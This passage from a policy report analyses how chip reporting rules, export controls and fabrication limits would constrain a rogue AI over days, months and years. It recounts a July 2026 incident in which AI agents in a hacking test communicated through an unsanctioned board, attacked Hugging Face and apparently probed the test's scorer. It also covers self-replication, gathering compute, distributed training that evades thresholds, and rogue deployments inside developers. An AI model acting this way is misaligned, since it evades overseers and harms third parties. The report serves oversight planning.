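| European Union | Operators above 500 kilowatts, for energy purposes | No duty in the AI Act | Developers above 10²⁵ operations |
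| China | Companies selling data-center services, through licensing | Internet companies | Developers register some public services, not training runs |
| Malaysia | No duty in the chip-export rule, which covers departures | No duty in that rule | No duty in that rule |
| Singapore | Designated companies report security incidents | No duty in the 2024 amendments | No duty in those amendments |
| Norway | Data-center operators | No duty to report individual customers in the registration rule | No duty in that rule |

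These laws give governments scattered pieces of the information they would need. A European official might know that a building uses 20 megawatts, and that a certain developer has passed 10²⁵ operations in training a model, without any record connecting the two. The simplest improvement would be to ask data centers that already file reports to include the number and type of their AI chips and the names of their largest customers. This would work with existing chips and technology.

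### Bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is the American bill that comes closest to tracking chips after a sale. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require some way of detecting whether exported chips had gone to prohibited destinations (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose among several methods, including location signals and on-site audits. Rehman points out that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, and that owners could hide chips before an expected visit. Nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits for this reason.

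The Semiconductor Industry Association has publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an account by Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that representatives of Nvidia, the industry's largest company, told him tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account concerns whether tracking is possible, which is a lower standard than whether it could withstand a government trying to defeat it.

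In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act had a realistic chance of becoming law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the annual defense act and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills being considered for the defense act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last consent that three such bills needed. These three probably include the Chip Security Act, though Faisal's main example is the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

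The Remote Access Security Act was still a bill when BIS issued its November rule. It would let the government restrict rentals, but to learn who was renting, officials would still need cloud companies to identify and report their customers.

The Chip Security Act would require a chip to have a tracking mechanism when someone exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The requirement would not cover chips that stay in the United States, or chips already installed in a country such as Malaysia that stay there with the same owner. For covered chips, a location check would show that a cluster was in Johor, but not who had rented it or what they were training.

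## Which form of control would matter against an AI system acting on its own

Export licenses and customer checks are designed for cases where a person or company decides what the chips do. But much of the worry behind this debate is about an AI system that improves itself, escapes its developer's control, and gathers computing power to run more copies or train a better successor. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the think tank RAND, uses "rogue AI" to mean a system that operates outside human control and in ways its developers and users did not intend.

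Copying a rogue AI would take far less time than making chips for it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can carry in 2.2 hours. A copy can then run on about 16 H100s. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build. What each form of control can do therefore depends on how long the system has been loose:

| Time since escape | Chips it could use | Who could intervene | What they would need to know |
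|---|---|---|---|
| Days or weeks | Chips already running | The developer, data-center operators, cloud companies | Which machines are running copies |
| Months | Also rented chips and chips now in delivery | Cloud companies, chip sellers, banks, export officials | Who is really behind a customer or an order |
| Years | Also chips that nobody has made yet | Governments with authority over ASML, TSMC and the memory makers | How many chips exist and who receives new ones |

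Evidence on whether AI systems could spread like this is incomplete, and some of it is old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports 2025 tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did well on tasks related to obtaining compute but were less consistent on other tasks that replication would require. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two 2025 studies with conflicting results, neither of which showed a model replicating over a long period while overcoming realistic obstacles. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), models copied themselves to other machines in controlled tests. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the older results probably understate what the strongest systems can do.

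### Days and weeks: the July 2026 incident

In the first days or weeks, upstream control does nothing directly, because the rogue AI would be using chips that suppliers delivered long ago. The closest real example so far is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and had meant to isolate them from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and some managed to run their own code on its servers. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is at Redwood Research, which studies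 how to keep AI systems under control.)

The first agent posted on the board on the evening of July 8, and by the afternoon of July 11 hundreds were taking part in the attack. No supply measure works that fast. BIS's November rule gives data-center operators 90 days to obtain a license, and a halt in ASML's deliveries might not affect chip supply for most of a year.

The agents also needed no new hardware, since they ran on computers OpenAI was already using and broke into ones Hugging Face was already using. Even if each of the 700 agents had needed its own copy of a model on 16 H100s, they would have occupied 11,200 chips, about 1.5 percent of the capacity of Microsoft's Atlanta site. The real number may well have been lower, since many agents can share one copy.

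The incident is weaker evidence about whether such agents would try to gather computing power. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Activity fell on July 12, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators. If the agents had copied their model to outside machines, the end of a test at OpenAI would not have stopped the copies. Wijk and colleagues had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the records, though they knew those agents made mistakes. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the related compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

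In an emergency like this, the developer could act first because it controls the computers and has the agents' records. If copies of the agents had spread, the operators of other data centers would also have to act, and they would need to know what to look for. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises that simulated a US government response to rogue AI agents. The government's main needs were to work out who or what was behind the attack and to have a plan beforehand. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how to design such a plan as an open research question, along with which chips governments would have to monitor after halting AI development.

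### Months: rented chips and chips in delivery

A rogue AI that could earn or steal money might rent chips through an ordinary cloud account. About 9 million H100-equivalents were available to rent at the end of 2025. At $2 per chip per hour, 16 H100s cost about $770 a day. Finding thousands of unused chips would be harder because demand for running AI models is growing much faster than supply, according to a May 2026 estimate by Epoch AI.

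A cloud company can close an account within minutes, but only if it knows something is wrong. An identity check would stop an AI system that had no identity to offer, but might not stop one that had people open an account for it, whether by hiring or deceiving them. The cloud company would then have to notice something odd in how the customer used the chips or paid for them.

Upstream control begins to help at this stage, because some chips are still on their way to customers. At recent growth rates, suppliers will sell about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Installation takes between a few weeks and three months, so perhaps 3 to 8 million would be waiting to enter service at any time. Nvidia or a server maker could hold back a suspicious order, and BIS already treats foreign data centers that won't disclose their owners as suspect. But the seller, like the cloud company, would need to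 know who is really behind the purchase.

### Training a successor on scattered chips

A rogue AI would need far more hardware to train a better model from scratch than to run copies of itself. Large clusters are easy to find, so the ability to prevent such training depends largely on whether the AI could use many small clusters instead.

Ordinary training needs a very fast network because groups of chips exchange model updates after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years. Distributed training reduces the traffic. In one method, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps, then the sites average their changes and continue from the result. Sites that exchange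 updates every 500 steps instead of every step send 500 times less data.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them wastes some of the work, and the loss increases with the number of sites. In published experiments, going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model.

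*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that link their own data centers and small owners who pool their chips. The large companies can already link their data centers fairly well. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections that ordinary data centers could obtain. Its researchers also mixed older and newer chips without making the model worse, which is another reason not to disregard a stock of older chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites. Sites of that size would be as visible as any other large data centers.

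Small owners are much further behind. At the end of 2025, their largest training runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as the leading models. That compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, so small owners would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI thinks the method could work at that scale but doubts that anyone will pool enough chips this decade.

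Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, is more worried, because a developer trying to avoid regulation might accept a high cost. Rahman simulated training runs of up to two years on sites with no more than 16 H100-equivalents each, the limit below which the draft treaty would leave clusters unmonitored:

| Training compute reached (operations) | Sites | Hardware cost | Compute that would give an equally good model in one cluster |
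|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The first two rows are a problem for the draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The last row is more reassuring. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs over 120 times as much as one of 10²⁵, and a single cluster could train an equally good model with about a fifth of the compute. The simulation also extrapolates a long way. The largest real run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, and the experiments behind the efficiency estimates involved at most 16 copies of a model. Rahman thinks the finding that scattered clusters can cross the legal thresholds is robust, but that the exact figures above 10²⁶ are very uncertain.

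Unlike Rahman's hypothetical developer, a rogue AI wouldn't own the hardware. For the largest run in the table, it would have to keep control of about 75,000 chips at 4,706 sites, perhaps for two years, without the owners noticing. Improving an existing model would be much easier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* points out that post-training, the later stage in which developers add abilities to a model, suits scattered clusters particularly well. One such project has already used more than 800 machines.

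Rahman rates chip tracking among the most effective countermeasures, because scattered training wastes so much compute that it needs more chips in total. A register that starts at the factory would make chips easier to track, so upstream control and downstream oversight depend on each other in this case.

### Years: the limit set by chip factories

Over several years, control of fabrication would limit how much hardware a rogue AI could gather. An AI that could copy software in hours still couldn't copy an EUV machine or the thousands of suppliers behind it. If the world had about 31 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, they could have run at most 1.9 million copies of a model that needs 16 H100s per copy. If the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the maximum would be about 12 million copies two years later. If production halted, the maximum would stay near 1.9 million once the chips already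 in the pipeline had arrived.

A world with 1.9 million copies of a rogue AI would still be dangerous. The limit on the number of chips would not stop the AI from becoming more capable, because better algorithms would let the same hardware train more capable models each year. Chip failures would shrink the stock only slowly, assuming the rogue AI could keep the remaining chips powered and repaired.

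Governments would also need to keep control of the factories and know where the chips were going. A rogue AI that had been active for years might own companies through human partners, and those companies could order chips like any other customer. Refusing those orders would require the same knowledge of customers that cloud companies need in the earlier months.

### RAND's last resorts

Vermeer examined three actions the United States might take alone and at short notice if a rogue AI spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. All three would act on hardware already in place.

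The most drastic option against an AI system acting on its own is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power grids. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how many computers would fail, partly because buildings shield what is inside them. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. People could also lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI.

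Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and coordinate. But the internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, with many owners in many countries. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some key cables could disrupt most traffic, though a capable AI might find other routes. The existing copies would keep running, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

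The third option is to release specialized AI tools that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or delete its copies. These tools are speculative, and people could lose control of them too.

Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, and that prevention and advance planning matter much more. He leaves local measures, such as cutting power to a data center, out of the study, but notes that they would probably be better when authorities can identify specific targets. To identify them, authorities would need to know where the chips are and which ones the AI is using. An up-to-date register of data centers would therefore be more useful in such an emergency than control over the production of new chips.

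### What limiting supply beforehand would achieve

Advocates of upstream control can reply that it has most of its effect before an escape, by limiting how many chips exist for a rogue AI to seize.

Suppose the world's stock grows from its level of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a rogue AI gets hold of 0.1 percent of it two years later:

| World growth per year | World stock after two years | Chips seized | Copies at 16 per copy |
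|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 125 million | 125,000 | 7,800 |
| 1.5-fold | 45 million | 45,000 | 2,800 |

Rahman estimates that 125,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for a scattered training run of 10²⁶ operations, but 45,000 would not. Slower growth could therefore matter a good deal to whether the system could train a successor. It would matter much less if a few hundred copies of the system could do the damage.

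The reply is sound, but it supports a policy that no government has adopted. Export controls mainly change who receives chips. To reduce the total number of chips, governments would have to limit production for everyone, including the American companies that buy most of them.

The other reply is that slower growth gives people more time to build oversight. That time would be useful, because tamper-resistant chips and most methods for checking what chips are doing are not ready yet, but only if somebody works on them during the delay.

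Slower growth also has a side effect. A very long training run is normally a bad idea, because a competitor can start later with better chips, better software and more money, and still finish first. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and investment. At recent growth factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5, T is about 4.5 months. Under a strict treaty, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6, 50 and 3 percent, which makes T about two years. Chip controls alone would not slow software progress. If software efficiency kept tripling each year while hardware and investment grew at the treaty's rates, T would be about ten months.

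A hidden training run, whether by a company or a rogue AI, would thus have longer to finish before it became obsolete, but investigators would also have longer to find it. The extra time probably favors whoever is trying to build oversight, provided they start early.

### Inside the developer's own data center

A rogue AI might be more likely to start, and perhaps stay, in its own developer's data center than on smuggled chips or in a country with no rules, the cases both sides of the debate tend to picture. The developer's data center already has the AI's weights and more good chips than it could easily find elsewhere, and AI agents already have permission to use them. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One percent of that would run almost 1,100 copies of an AI at 16 chips each.

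METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied this possibility at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR defines a rogue deployment as a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It judged that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at the time, but could not have made them highly robust against attempts to detect and stop them. METR expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. The agents in the July incident, less than four months later, also began inside a developer's systems.

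Export rules have little bearing on this case, because an American developer already has its chips and uses them in the United States. Identifying the customer doesn't help much either, because the customer is a well-known AI company with a legitimate account. Even the power meters that inspectors might use could miss a rogue deployment that used only 1 percent of a site's computation.

The developer is best placed to notice an AI system acting on its own and can respond at once. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI now stops a flagged process immediately if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A developer following such a rule can act far faster than any government could. But outsiders have to trust the company to apply it even when stopping a valuable project would be expensive. METR's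 study was voluntary, and any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. Oversight aimed at this danger would give outside inspectors the right to examine how developers monitor their agents and require developers to show that they can shut those agents down.

This argument applies best to unreleased models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and let it run without supervision, and the best of these are not far behind the leading closed models. Barnett notes that some systems able to spread on their own might still be far too weak to cause large-scale harm. But a dangerous one could start on any 16 suitable chips, so a country where nobody checks who rents them would be a serious gap. A rogue AI that began inside a developer's data center could also move to such a country if the developer failed to stop it first.
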